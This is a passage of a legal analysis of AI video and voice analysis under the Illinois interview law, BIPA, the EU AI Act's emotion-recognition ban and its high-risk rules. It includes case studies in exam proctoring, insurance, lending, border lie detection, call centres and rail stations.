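
The Illinois video interview law refers to AI analysis of videos that applicants submit, but it is unclear whether this includes software that reads a transcript of the video. I think it does, because the words come from the video and the applicant has the same need to know that software is judging them. The law does not cover AI interviews conducted by phone, because there is no video.

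BIPA could also apply to making the transcript. Katelin Cruz is suing the company behind an AI meeting assistant that recorded her voice in an online meeting (*Fireflies.ai Complaint*, 2025). Meeting software often has to tell speakers apart, and one way to do so is to create a voiceprint, which measures what makes each voice distinctive. A recorded interview has only one speaker, so a vendor can transcribe it without a voiceprint.

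These laws may therefore not help a deaf applicant whose interview is transcribed incorrectly. In most states, they would not even entitle her to know that software had scored her answers, and she would have to rely on disability law.

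## The EU AI Act's ban on emotion recognition and its high-risk rules

The EU AI Act covers interview software whether it scores faces, voices or only words. The Act came into force in August 2024. Most of its duties fall on the provider, which develops and supplies the AI system and is usually the vendor, and the deployer, which uses the system and is usually the employer. The Act also applies to a vendor in Utah that sells to employers in the EU.

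Two sets of rules in the Act matter for interviews. The Act bans software that infers people's emotions at work. It classes most other software that evaluates candidates as high-risk, so employers may use it only if it meets detailed requirements. A tool that falls under both sets of rules is banned.

### The ban on inferring emotions

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) has banned selling or using AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban was not in the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. The reasons for the ban include employers' power over workers and scientific doubts about reading emotions.

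The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, apply the ban on emotion recognition in the workplace to candidates during selection and hiring, although an applicant who records her answers in her bedroom is not obviously in a workplace. The Commission argues that the imbalance of power already exists at that stage, and that other parts of the Act treat recruitment as part of employment. The guidelines are non-binding, as Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, points out in *Prohibited practices*, so a vendor could still ask a court to read "workplace" more narrowly. I think the Commission's reading would probably prevail, because a narrower one would let an employer analyse a candidate's emotions until the day it hired her.

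The ban does not define "infer emotions", so the Commission relies on Article 3(39), which defines an emotion recognition system as one for "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" of people from their biometric data. Biometric data is defined more broadly here than in the GDPR, because it does not have to be capable of identifying anyone. Facial expressions, tone of voice, posture and typing rhythm all count as biometric data.

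Recital 18, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, gives examples of emotions, including happiness, anger, excitement and contempt. It excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. It also excludes "the mere detection of readily apparent expressions, gestures or movements", unless the software uses them to identify or infer emotions.

The exceptions for medical and safety reasons are unlikely to help an employer choosing between candidates. The Commission interprets safety as the protection of life and health, so a bank could not look for nervous candidates to prevent theft. The Commission does accept emotion recognition for training if the results can't affect how an employer or university assesses the person. A university could therefore offer students practice interviews with feedback on how nervous they seem, as long as the feedback does not count towards a grade.

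### When interview software is high-risk

Point 4(a) of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers AI systems intended for recruitment or selection, in particular to place targeted job advertisements, to analyse and filter applications, and "to evaluate candidates". The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include an example that closely matches scored interviews, in which software scores each applicant's written or oral answers and the employer uses the resulting ranking to decide whom to invite to the next stage. According to a footnote, such a system could process video and talk to the applicant through an avatar, so the example also covers AI interviewers.

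Hiring software is still high-risk when a person makes the final decision, as long as it appreciably influences that decision, for example by ranking some applicants above others. Under New York City's Local Law 144, by contrast, employers can avoid the requirements by leaving the final decision to a person.

A provider can still claim an exemption under Article 6(3) if its software performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, improves work that a person has already completed, or checks past decisions for unusual patterns. Software that schedules interviews would qualify. The exemption never covers profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically, so it would not apply to software that scores candidates. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database.

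Vendors can't avoid the high-risk rules by splitting a product into parts. A program that only transcribes interviews for recruiters to read might be exempt, but if its transcripts feed a scoring model, the Commission treats the two as one high-risk system. The vendor would then have to consider how transcription errors affect a deaf applicant's score, even if it bought the speech recogniser from another company.

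The Commission published this draft on 19 May 2026. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026), it extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year, but none had appeared by early December. The final version will not be binding either, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but national authorities are likely to follow it, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*.

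### Five tools under the rules

The table applies the Act's text and the Commission's two sets of guidelines to five tools an employer might use on a recorded interview.

| Tool | Banned in hiring? | High-risk? | Words that decide it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scores enthusiasm from the voice | Yes | The ban prevails | "infer emotions" |
| Counts smiles | No, unless it infers a mood | Yes, if the count affects selection | "mere detection of readily apparent expressions" |
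| Infers personality from the face | Probably not | Yes | "emotions or intentions" |
| Scores only the transcript | No, in the Commission's view | Yes | "biometric data" |
| Measures fatigue | No | Yes, if it helps to evaluate candidates | "physical states, such as pain or fatigue" |

Recital 18's list of emotions does not include enthusiasm, but it is not exhaustive and does include excitement. Both sets of guidelines address the argument a vendor might make that enthusiasm is an attitude towards the job rather than an emotion. The Commission says that providers can't get round the rules by referring to attitudes, and gives the example of software that finds an "angry attitude" in biometric data.

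A tool that measures loudness and speaking rate and reports the result as "vocal energy" is harder to classify. A raised voice is a readily apparent expression, so measuring it is lawful. But if the vendor trained the model on human ratings of enthusiasm, the tool is estimating enthusiasm, whatever the score is called. The vendor could argue that the tool predicts only how enthusiastic someone sounds to a rater, not how she feels. A court might accept that distinction, but the ban would then cover little, because most emotion recognition software is trained on human raters' judgments of what they see or hear.

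If an employer asks a general-purpose multimodal model to describe a candidate's video and the description includes "seems nervous", the employer may also have used AI to infer an emotion, even without buying an emotion recognition product.

The Commission gives the example of a TV broadcaster that counts how often its presenters smile at the camera, which is not emotion recognition. It would be emotion recognition to infer from the lack of a smile that an employee is unhappy with customers. A shop that wants smiling staff could therefore score applicants on how often they smile, as long as the software draws no conclusion about their mood. The tool would still be high-risk, because a smile count that affects who advances is part of evaluating candidates.

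Extraversion is a lasting personality trait, whereas the emotions in Recital 18 are passing states. Software that estimates extraversion directly from facial movements, as Hickman and colleagues' models did, is therefore probably outside the ban. Software that first labels a face as happy or angry and then uses those labels to estimate extraversion does infer emotions, so the ban should apply. Neuroticism is less clear, because it largely describes how readily someone feels anxious or upset. A neuroticism score is close to a statement about emotions, but it describes a general tendency rather than what the person feels during the interview.

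The Act separately bans using biometric data to deduce certain protected characteristics, such as race, religion or sexual orientation, but personality is not one of them. Tools that assess personality are still clearly high-risk, and because they profile people, they don't qualify for the exemption from the high-risk rules.

Hirevue currently scores recorded interviews from their transcripts. The Commission's guidelines on the ban exclude software that infers emotions from written text, because text is not biometric data. Although a transcript comes from a voice, its words are not a characteristic of that voice. If the transcript also marked laughter, sighs or long pauses, the argument for excluding its analysis from the ban would be weaker.

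The text exclusion is open to a more basic doubt, because Article 5(1)(f) refers to AI systems that infer emotions and does not mention biometric data. The Commission added the biometric data condition "for consistency reasons", to match the definition in Article 3(39). A court that read the ban more literally could apply it to software that scores enthusiasm from an applicant's words.

**Fatigue.** If an employer used software to detect fatigue in applicants and rejected those it flagged, the system would be high-risk because it would be used to evaluate candidates. An alarm that only warns a driver who is falling asleep would probably be neither banned nor high-risk. If the driver's employer used the same readings to judge the driver's performance, the system would be high-risk under point 4(b), which covers monitoring and evaluating workers.

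A physical state can be hard to distinguish from an emotion. Software may use half-closed eyes as a sign of fatigue, which the Act leaves outside the ban, or of boredom, which the Commission treats as an emotion. The ban also covers general monitoring of stress at work. A vendor that sells a "fatigue score" for desk jobs would need to show that the score measures tiredness and not a lack of interest.

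### What high-risk status requires

Most of the duties fall on the provider, which knows how the model works.

| | Provider | Deployer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk | Identifies and reduces risks throughout the system's life | Monitors the system and reports serious problems |
| Data | Trains and tests on relevant, sufficiently representative data and checks for bias | Makes sure that any data it supplies suit the purpose |
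| Human oversight | Designs the system so that people can understand and override its output | Assigns trained people with the authority to do so |
| Records | Writes technical documentation and builds in automatic logs | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Information | Gives the deployer instructions, including the system's accuracy and limits | Tells applicants, and any affected workers and their representatives, that it uses the system |
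| Approval | Assesses compliance, adds the CE mark and registers the system | Follows the provider's instructions |

Ruth, the hypothetical applicant with facial paralysis, could benefit from several of these duties. The vendor would have to consider foreseeable risks to people like her and, where appropriate, describe in its instructions how well the software works for particular groups. A recruiter who knew that the score was unreliable for people with facial paralysis could ignore it.

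The Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy. It sets no minimum for the adverse impact ratio or for the correlation between the software's scores and job performance. Providers of recruitment software assess their own compliance, without an outside body. Public employers, such as state universities, must assess the software's effects on fundamental rights before using it, but most private employers don't have to.

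Rejected applicants will also have a right to an explanation of the software's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the explanation under Article 22 of the GDPR, this one is available even when software did not make the decision alone, so Ruth could ask for it even if a recruiter had considered her score. The explanation might not include how many points she lost for limited lip movement.

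An employer that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank interview transcripts changes the chatbot's purpose to a high-risk one. It then becomes a provider and takes on a provider's duties, even if it didn't intend to. The company that supplied the chatbot normally has to help with documentation and testing, unless it clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

### The revised timetable

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them by 16 months for recruitment software but left the ban on inferring emotions in force.

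| Date | What applies |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | The ban on inferring emotions at work and in education |
| 2 August 2025 | The rules on penalties, including for breaking the ban |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including the Article 50 disclosure duties |
| 2 December 2027 | The high-risk duties for recruitment software |
| 2 August 2030 | The deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

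Some software may stay exempt from the high-risk duties for much longer. If a vendor puts a system on the EU market before 2 December 2027, the duties apply only once the vendor significantly changes the design. The vendor can keep selling the unchanged system to new customers after that date. Interview software changes often, so few products are likely to stay exempt for many years. However, it is unclear whether retraining a model on new interviews would count as a significant change. The ban has no such exception for older systems.

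The right to an explanation formally took effect in August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems. The rules that define those systems don't apply until December 2027, so Ruth probably can't use the right before then.

The law firm Cobalt notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that Article 50 was not postponed. It requires the provider of an AI interviewer to make sure applicants know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. Deployers of emotion recognition systems must tell people when they are exposed to them. The ban covers work and education, so this duty matters mainly for other uses. Piñeiro (2026) reports in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* that the Commission published guidelines on these duties on 20 July 2026.

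An applicant who records answers to set questions does not talk to an AI, even if software scores the recording later. Article 50 therefore probably does not require anyone to tell her about the scoring. Until December 2027, she depends on the GDPR for that information.

The July regulation also allows providers, exceptionally, to use special category data, such as health data, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must also restrict access to the data, not pass them on, and delete them once the bias is corrected. A vendor could use this rule to test its software on people with facial paralysis. Employers may use such data under similar conditions, but the new rule does not require them to test anything.

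### Enforcement

National authorities enforce most of the rules. The maximum fine for breaking the ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of the high-risk duties, it is €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts in each case.

If a company sells an interview product built on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office, rather than a national authority, supervises the product. National authorities still supervise the employers that buy it.

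Several countries were late in setting up their authorities, which is one reason the European Union gave for the postponement. A lack of published fines would therefore be weak evidence that employers comply with the ban. The Dutch fine against Uber was for breaches of the GDPR, so it is not evidence of how the ban is enforced.

Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can get a vendor's documentation through the authority that supervises the AI system. This access could matter more to Ruth than a fine, because an equality body could find out how a model treats facial movement before anyone brings a claim. Ruth herself might have to sue to find out. But vendors don't have to produce most of this documentation until the high-risk duties apply.

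### Whether the ban leaves an escape route

One objection to the ban is that a vendor can avoid it by measuring the same facial movements without inferring an emotion from them. Ruth lost points because her lip corners moved so little. The software is probably lawful because it turns that movement directly into a lower extraversion score. If it had first given her a low happiness score and then deducted the points, it would have been unlawful, even though she would have lost the same number of points and the same job.

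The Commission's warning about attitudes doesn't solve this problem, because it applies to software that infers an emotion under another name, and the model that rejected Ruth never infers one. The scientific doubts behind the ban apply at least as strongly to judging personality from facial movements, so it is odd that the Act treats this so differently from inferring emotion.

The best defence of the ban's narrow scope is that the high-risk rules cover what it leaves out. A wider ban could also prohibit reasonable tests. For example, an airline may need software that checks a pilot's eyesight and reactions. The Commission lists this as a high-risk use in recruitment. From December 2027, the vendor of Ruth's tool will have to document the tool's risks and accuracy. Until then, the defence is much weaker, because the tool is outside the ban and the high-risk duties don't yet apply.

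### Whether the rules are too heavy

The opposite objection is that the high-risk rules cost too much for software that may only help a recruiter sort applications. The software is classed as high-risk whether a company has 30 applicants or 30,000, even if a person watches every video. According to the July regulation itself, compliance has been a heavier burden than expected, and keeping the original date risked a significant increase in costs.

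Much of the difficulty comes from missing technical standards. A provider that follows the official standards can presume that its system complies with the requirements they cover. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the others were still in development. Vendors therefore have little guidance on what level of accuracy is "appropriate".

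This is a good argument for the postponement, but a weaker one against the duties themselves. A vendor can spread the cost of testing and documentation over all its customers, and small vendors may use simplified documents. An employer also needs much of the same evidence to defend itself against a discrimination claim. If a vendor can't afford to find out whether its scores are accurate and whom they disadvantage, an employer has little reason to rely on the scores.

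## Video analysis in exams, insurance, lending, border checks and customer service

Outside hiring, organisations analyse video and speech mostly to catch cheating, fraud or lies, or to find out how customers feel. The software resembles interview software, but the law often differs. In the EU, a company may not infer a job applicant's emotions from her voice, but it may infer those of a customer who phones to complain. People may also find it hard to refuse the analysis, because they need to pass the exam, get a claim paid or cross the border.

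### Exams: Robin Pocornie and Proctorio

Robin Pocornie was a master's student in bioinformatics at the Vrije Universiteit (VU) in Amsterdam when the pandemic moved exams online. The university used Proctorio, software that supervises students through their webcams. Before releasing the questions, Proctorio used face detection to check that someone was present. Face detection looks for a face in the picture without identifying the person. The software also monitored movement at the student's desk during the exam.

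Pocornie, who is Black, said that Proctorio often failed to find her face and showed messages such as "face not found" or "room too dark". It also cut off her access to the questions several times during an exam, so she had to log in again. According to NL Times' *Anti-cheating software was not biased against VU student's skin color* (2023), she said it recognised her only after she pointed an extra light at her face. She complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. The institute's rulings are not binding, and it can't impose fines or award damages, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022).

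In December 2022, the Institute found in an interim ruling that Pocornie had established a presumption of discrimination. According to its press release, reproduced in PONT Data&Privacy's *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022), she could rely on more general evidence because she had no effective way to examine the software, an approach the EU's Court of Justice allows. Research showed that face detection tends to work less well on darker skin, and both sides agreed that the software had sometimes caused her trouble.

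The university replied that Proctorio denied any discrimination and that an outside investigation had found none. It also said its login records did not show that she had exceptional difficulty. The Institute was not satisfied because the investigation was not public and the university had not properly compared her with other students. It gave the university ten weeks to provide better evidence.

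The university succeeded. In its final ruling, on 17 October 2023, the Institute accepted that Pocornie had no more login problems than other students, and attributed the ones she had to her internet connection or her glasses. It added that Proctorio or similar software could still discriminate in another situation.

The Institute did criticise how the university handled her complaint. Ad Valvas' *VU didn't discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint* reports that the university took seven months to deal with it and that the Institute considered the delay discriminatory. VU Amsterdam's own statement, *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), describes the finding more mildly, as a lack of "sufficient care". The university apologised and said it would reconsider whether and how to hold remote exams.

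One of the university's own professors had written the statistical report in its defence. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom analysed the report for the Racism and Technology Center, which had helped Pocornie bring the case. Bits of Freedom's *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023) argues that the report did not prove the software was free of discrimination, and that the Institute should have examined the software in general, not just in Pocornie's case.

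This criticism is partly justified. A student who solves the problem with a lamp will have fewer failed logins afterwards, so comparing totals can miss her extra effort. But the Institute had to decide what happened to Pocornie, and general research on face detection can't show what caused her failed logins. A test like the one on Retorio's software, changing only the lighting or the glasses in the same recording, would have been better evidence for either side.

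Under the AI Act, software that looks for signs of cheating during an exam is high-risk. The European Commission's draft guidelines would exempt a tool that only checks identity, because a human supervisor decides whether the student can continue. They would also exempt a tool that a supervisor uses only to confirm a suspicion she already has. Neither exemption would cover software that locks a student out by itself, as Pocornie said Proctorio did.

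### Insurance: Lemonade's claim videos

Lemonade, an online insurer based in New York, asks customers who make a claim to record a video on their phone explaining what happened. According to Claims Journal (2021), the company tweeted in May 2021 that its AI "carefully analyzes these videos for signs of fraud" and could detect non-verbal signs that traditional insurers miss. It also said in these tweets that it collected more than 1,600 data points about its customers.

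Many readers took this to mean that the software judged honesty from people's faces, and some accused Lemonade of racial discrimination. The company deleted the tweets two days later (Vanian, 2021, *Insurance firm Lemonade backtracks on claims it uses A.I*). Lemonade said in a blog post that it did not use emotion recognition and never let AI decline claims automatically (quoted in PropertyCasualty360, 2021, *Lemonade's tweet causes uproar over its use of AI*). Its finance chief, Tim Bixby, told Claims Journal that such readings of people's appearance had been "shown to be easily flawed".

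Lemonade said that by "non-verbal cues" it had meant facial recognition, which it used to spot the same person making claims under different names. This is a more plausible use, since software can match faces far more reliably than it can detect lies. But the GDPR has stricter rules for facial recognition than for scoring expressions, and Illinois's biometric law may also apply.

Carlton Fields' *AI Insurance Company Faces Class Action* describes a lawsuit that customers brought against Lemonade, which later agreed to pay $4 million to settle claims over facial data. No customer is known to have been denied an insurance payout because of a facial expression, so the case is better evidence of how loosely companies describe their software than of how insurers treat claimants. As with Hirevue and lie detection, Lemonade's own marketing caused much of its trouble.

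### Lending: Ping An's loan interviews

There is much less evidence on lending. The Economist reported in 2018 that Ping An, a large Chinese insurance and finance group, let people apply for loans through an app. Applicants answered questions on video about their income and how they planned to repay. Software monitored about 50 small facial movements to judge whether applicants were telling the truth, and flagged some for closer scrutiny.

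There is no well-documented case of Ping An refusing a borrower for this reason, and no published error rate that outsiders could check. It is also unclear whether the company still uses the method. The report is worth taking seriously as a description of what a large lender was willing to try, but it does not establish that the method worked or harmed anyone.

Someone who badly needs a loan has more reason to be nervous than someone who could manage without it. If the software treats signs of nervousness as signs of lying, it will flag honest people in financial difficulty more often than honest people who are financially secure.

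A European lender that copied the method would face several sets of rules. The AI Act classes both emotion recognition and software that assesses a person's creditworthiness as high-risk. Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reports that banks were glad of the extra time to comply but have had to disclose chatbots to customers since August. The EU's newer Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules were due to apply from 20 November 2026, also requires lenders to base creditworthiness assessments on relevant information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and a lender would struggle to show that mouth movements qualify.

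### Borders: the iBorderCtrl lie detector

The EU spent about €4.5 million on iBorderCtrl, a research project that tested automated lie detection on travellers. Security agencies in Hungary, Latvia and Greece took part. A traveller uploaded a picture of her passport from home and answered questions from an avatar dressed as a border guard. Software analysed her expressions, gaze and posture through the webcam to detect brief movements that its developers at Manchester Metropolitan University associated with lying. At the border, a guard scanned a code and saw a score out of 100.

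A reporter for The Intercept tried the system before crossing from Serbia to Hungary (*We Tested Europe's New Lie Detector for Travelers*, 2019). She answered all 16 questions honestly, but the software judged four of her answers false and gave her a score of 48. A Hungarian officer said the result suggested further checks, though nobody carried them out. She saw her result only after formally requesting her data.

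The developers reported 75% accuracy in a test on 32 people. If that means 24 correct results, the true accuracy could plausibly be from 58% to 87%. Even 75% would be far too low for a border, where most people are presumably honest. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 travellers lie, and the software correctly classifies 75% of liars and 75% of honest travellers. It would flag 75 liars and 2,475 honest travellers, so 97% of the people it flagged would be honest.

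The developers acknowledged that their test included fewer women than men, and fewer Asian or Arabic participants than white Europeans. Giovanni Buttarelli, then the EU's data protection supervisor, worried that the system might discriminate by ethnic origin. A spokesperson for iBorderCtrl declined to answer The Intercept's questions, but the project's website said that discrimination could not occur because the test was voluntary. Voluntary participation does not rule out discrimination, since software can make more mistakes about one group of volunteers than another.

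Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament, asked the EU's research agency for the iBorderCtrl project's documents. The agency released only some of them, and he sued in March 2019. In December 2021, the EU's General Court ordered the agency to reconsider parts of its refusal. According to Breyer's *iBorderCtrl*, the public could see general discussion of the ethics and legality of lie detection, but the agency could withhold material on how reliable iBorderCtrl was and whether it might discriminate. The court accepted that disclosure could harm the commercial interests of the companies and universities involved.

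The Court of Justice dismissed Breyer's appeal in September 2023 but corrected some of the lower court's reasoning, as De Bandt's *Breyer Case* explains. The General Court had noted that the project's participants were obliged to respect fundamental rights. The Court of Justice replied that this obligation does not show that they did so, and so can't justify keeping documents secret. Applicants face a similar problem when a vendor assures them that its software complies with the law but won't release the evidence.

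Breyer goes further in *Breyer's lawsuit forces EU to publish secret AI surveillance research*, where he says the released documents prove that everyone involved knew it would be illegal and unethical to use the lie detector. He is a campaigner, and he bases this claim on heavily redacted documents. His criticism of the testing is better supported. In answers to his parliamentary questions, the home affairs commissioner admitted that the project had not measured how many travellers it classed as possible liars, how often it was wrong, or whether it made more errors with some groups.

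The European Commission defended iBorderCtrl as research that was never meant to be put into use, and said independent experts had assessed the proposal. But Breyer points to a communications plan in which the project's partners recognised that using the technology would require new laws and planned to promote them. The pilot was due to end in August 2019. No EU country is known to have adopted the lie detector for routine border checks, but the EU funded a follow-up project, TRESSPASS, to test technology for assessing travellers' sincerity.

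### Customer service: Budapest Bank's callers

The best-documented case of a company analysing its callers' emotions is that of Budapest Bank in Hungary. The bank recorded customer service calls and used software to search the recordings for keywords and signs of the speaker's emotional state. The software then ranked customers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry, and employees used the ranking to choose whom to call back.

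The bank didn't tell callers about this analysis, so they had no real opportunity to object. It defended the practice as a legitimate way to check the quality of its service and keep customers. In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority rejected this defence and fined the bank 250 million forints, about €650,000. The bank had identified a high risk to people's rights in its own impact assessment but had done little to reduce it.

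The direct effect on most callers was probably small, and an angry customer might have welcomed a call back. The authority did not have to show that anyone had received worse service. Data protection law can therefore be used against practices that would be hard to challenge as discrimination, because discrimination law requires someone to identify a disadvantaged group.

The AI Act does not ban systems that infer callers' emotions, but the Commission's draft guidelines class them as high-risk, even when a company uses them only for statistics or to transfer angry callers to a person. According to CMS's *EU Commission issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a call centre may track its customers' emotions but not its employees'. Because a call recording includes both voices, software that analyses all of it could break the ban on tracking employees' emotions, even if the company only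 wants to know about the customer.

Callers in the United States have sued under eavesdropping laws. In February 2025, Judge Rita Lin allowed people who had phoned companies such as Verizon and Hulu to sue Google over its call-centre software. The callers say the software listened to and transcribed their calls without their consent. Their claim doesn't depend on emotion analysis, so it could also affect companies that use such software only to transcribe calls.

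### Public places: Network Rail's cameras

Network Rail, the state-owned company that runs Britain's rail infrastructure, began testing AI cameras at major stations in 2022. Most tests concerned safety and crime, such as trespassing, overcrowding, bicycle theft and slippery floors. But cameras at ticket barriers photographed passengers, and the system sent the pictures to Amazon's Rekognition software to estimate the passengers' age and gender.

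According to documents obtained by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, the system could also assess whether people were happy, sad or angry. *Network Rail denies using AI cameras to detect passengers' emotions* (Lancefield, 2024) reports that the company wrote that it could use this information to "measure satisfaction" and "maximise advertising and retail revenue".

Network Rail replied that it had not analysed emotions and that the part of the trial dealing with age and gender had ended. Purple Transform, the consultancy running the tests, said that it had ruled out emotion detection and stored no images, according to Xataka On's *Officials Used AI Cameras to 'Read' Emotions on UK Subways*. The documents are good evidence of what Network Rail considered doing, but they don't prove that it did so. The documents and the denials could both be true, because Rekognition can estimate emotion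 along with age and gender, and a customer can ignore the emotion estimate.

Nobody has identified a passenger who was treated differently because of the trial. Big Brother Watch's *UK train stations trialled Amazon emotion detection that could feed you adverts* (2024) mainly objects that the public didn't know about the trial and that Network Rail combined safety technology with what the group calls "pseudoscientific tools". The group complained to the Information Commissioner, who is not known to have published a decision.

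The safety part of the trial is easier to defend, because a camera that detects someone on the tracks can save a life without estimating that person's age or mood. Counting passengers doesn't require pictures of their faces. Loughborough University's *New AI-powered train monitoring system could help reduce overcrowding on UK railways* describes a system that estimates how full each carriage is from depth measurements alone, without recording conventional video.

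### How the AI Act treats students, customers and travellers

The Act's treatment of emotion recognition depends on where it takes place and who is subject to it.

| Person | Inferring emotions from face or voice | Other analysis of the recording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Student in an exam | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | High-risk if it looks for cheating |
| Insurance claimant | High-risk | Usually not high-risk |
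| Loan applicant | High-risk | High-risk if it assesses creditworthiness |
| Traveller at a border | High-risk, if other laws allow it | High-risk if it detects lies or assesses risk |
| Caller or station passenger | High-risk | Usually not high-risk |

The Act lists software that assesses risk or sets prices for life and health insurance as high-risk, but not software that checks a claim for a stolen bicycle. If an insurer matches faces to find duplicate claims, it has to follow data protection law, but the software may not be high-risk. If the insurer uses software to infer guilt from a claimant's face, that software is high-risk because it counts as emotion recognition, which includes inferring intentions.

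What counts as education can also be hard to decide. A university is not allowed to use emotion recognition in an admissions test. But CMS lists emotion detection in an online language course among the uses outside the ban, presumably because the company selling the course is not an educational institution, though a learner who gets a certificate from such a company might see little difference between the two.

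The rules for high-risk systems are stricter for emotion recognition than for hiring software in one respect. An emotion recognition vendor needs an outside body to assess compliance unless it fully applies the official standards, most of which are still missing. Lenders that use high-risk software, and insurers that use it to price life or health policies, must also assess its effects on fundamental rights beforehand, which most private employers do not have to do.

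Travellers get less information than most people because vendors and authorities register high-risk border systems in a part of the EU database that the public can't see. Another reporter might therefore still have to request her own data to find out how a lie detector had scored her.

Most of these high-risk duties start only in December 2027, but the disclosure duties already apply (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). A company in the EU must now tell callers if it infers their emotions. I doubt that the usual announcement about recording calls for training is enough, because callers can't tell from it that software is judging their mood. The Act doesn't apply to stations in Britain, where passengers have to rely on data protection and equality law.

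### Discrimination law in services

Suppose Ruth, the hypothetical job applicant with facial paralysis, makes an insurance claim by video, and software flags her as suspicious because her face moves so little. In Britain, she would be better protected as a customer than as a job applicant, because service providers, unlike employers, have to plan for disabled people they don't yet know about. The insurer should therefore have considered people with unusual facial movement before it introduced the software, and offered another way to make a claim.

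EU law has the opposite pattern. The directive that protects disabled people from discrimination covers employment, but not insurance, lending or education. The Commission proposed closing this gap in 2008, but the member states have never agreed. Ruth would have to rely on national law, which varies between countries. A separate directive on race does cover education and services, so a student in another EU country could make the same kind of complaint as Pocornie. Since June 2025, EU accessibility rules have also required consumer banking services, including loans, to accommodate disabled people.

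In the United States, Title VII applies only to jobs. The Americans with Disabilities Act also covers banks, insurance offices and other businesses open to the public. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a person refused by a lender to the specific reasons, a right that rejected job applicants usually lack. If the software had counted her facial expressions against her, the lender might have to say so.

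### Consent when people need the service

Like job applicants, most people facing an exam or a border check can't freely refuse it, so their consent is a weak lawful basis for video analysis unless they have an equally good alternative.

In June 2020, the University of Amsterdam's central student council and one student asked a court to stop the university from using Proctorio in that month's exams, as *Amsterdam court case* describes. They argued that students should have the right to refuse. The university replied that it had no other way to hold the exams, because the pandemic had closed its buildings. The court sided with the university, and an appeal court agreed in 2021. The university did not need the students' consent, because holding exams was part of its public task.

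The decision made sense when the buildings were closed, but the argument for it is much weaker now that students can sit exams in a hall. A university can let students choose between remote supervision and a supervised room, so that a student whose face the software can't find can still sit the exam. An insurer can accept a written claim, and a lender can ask for payslips. But if the alternative takes weeks longer or costs more, people who need the money quickly still have little choice but to use video.
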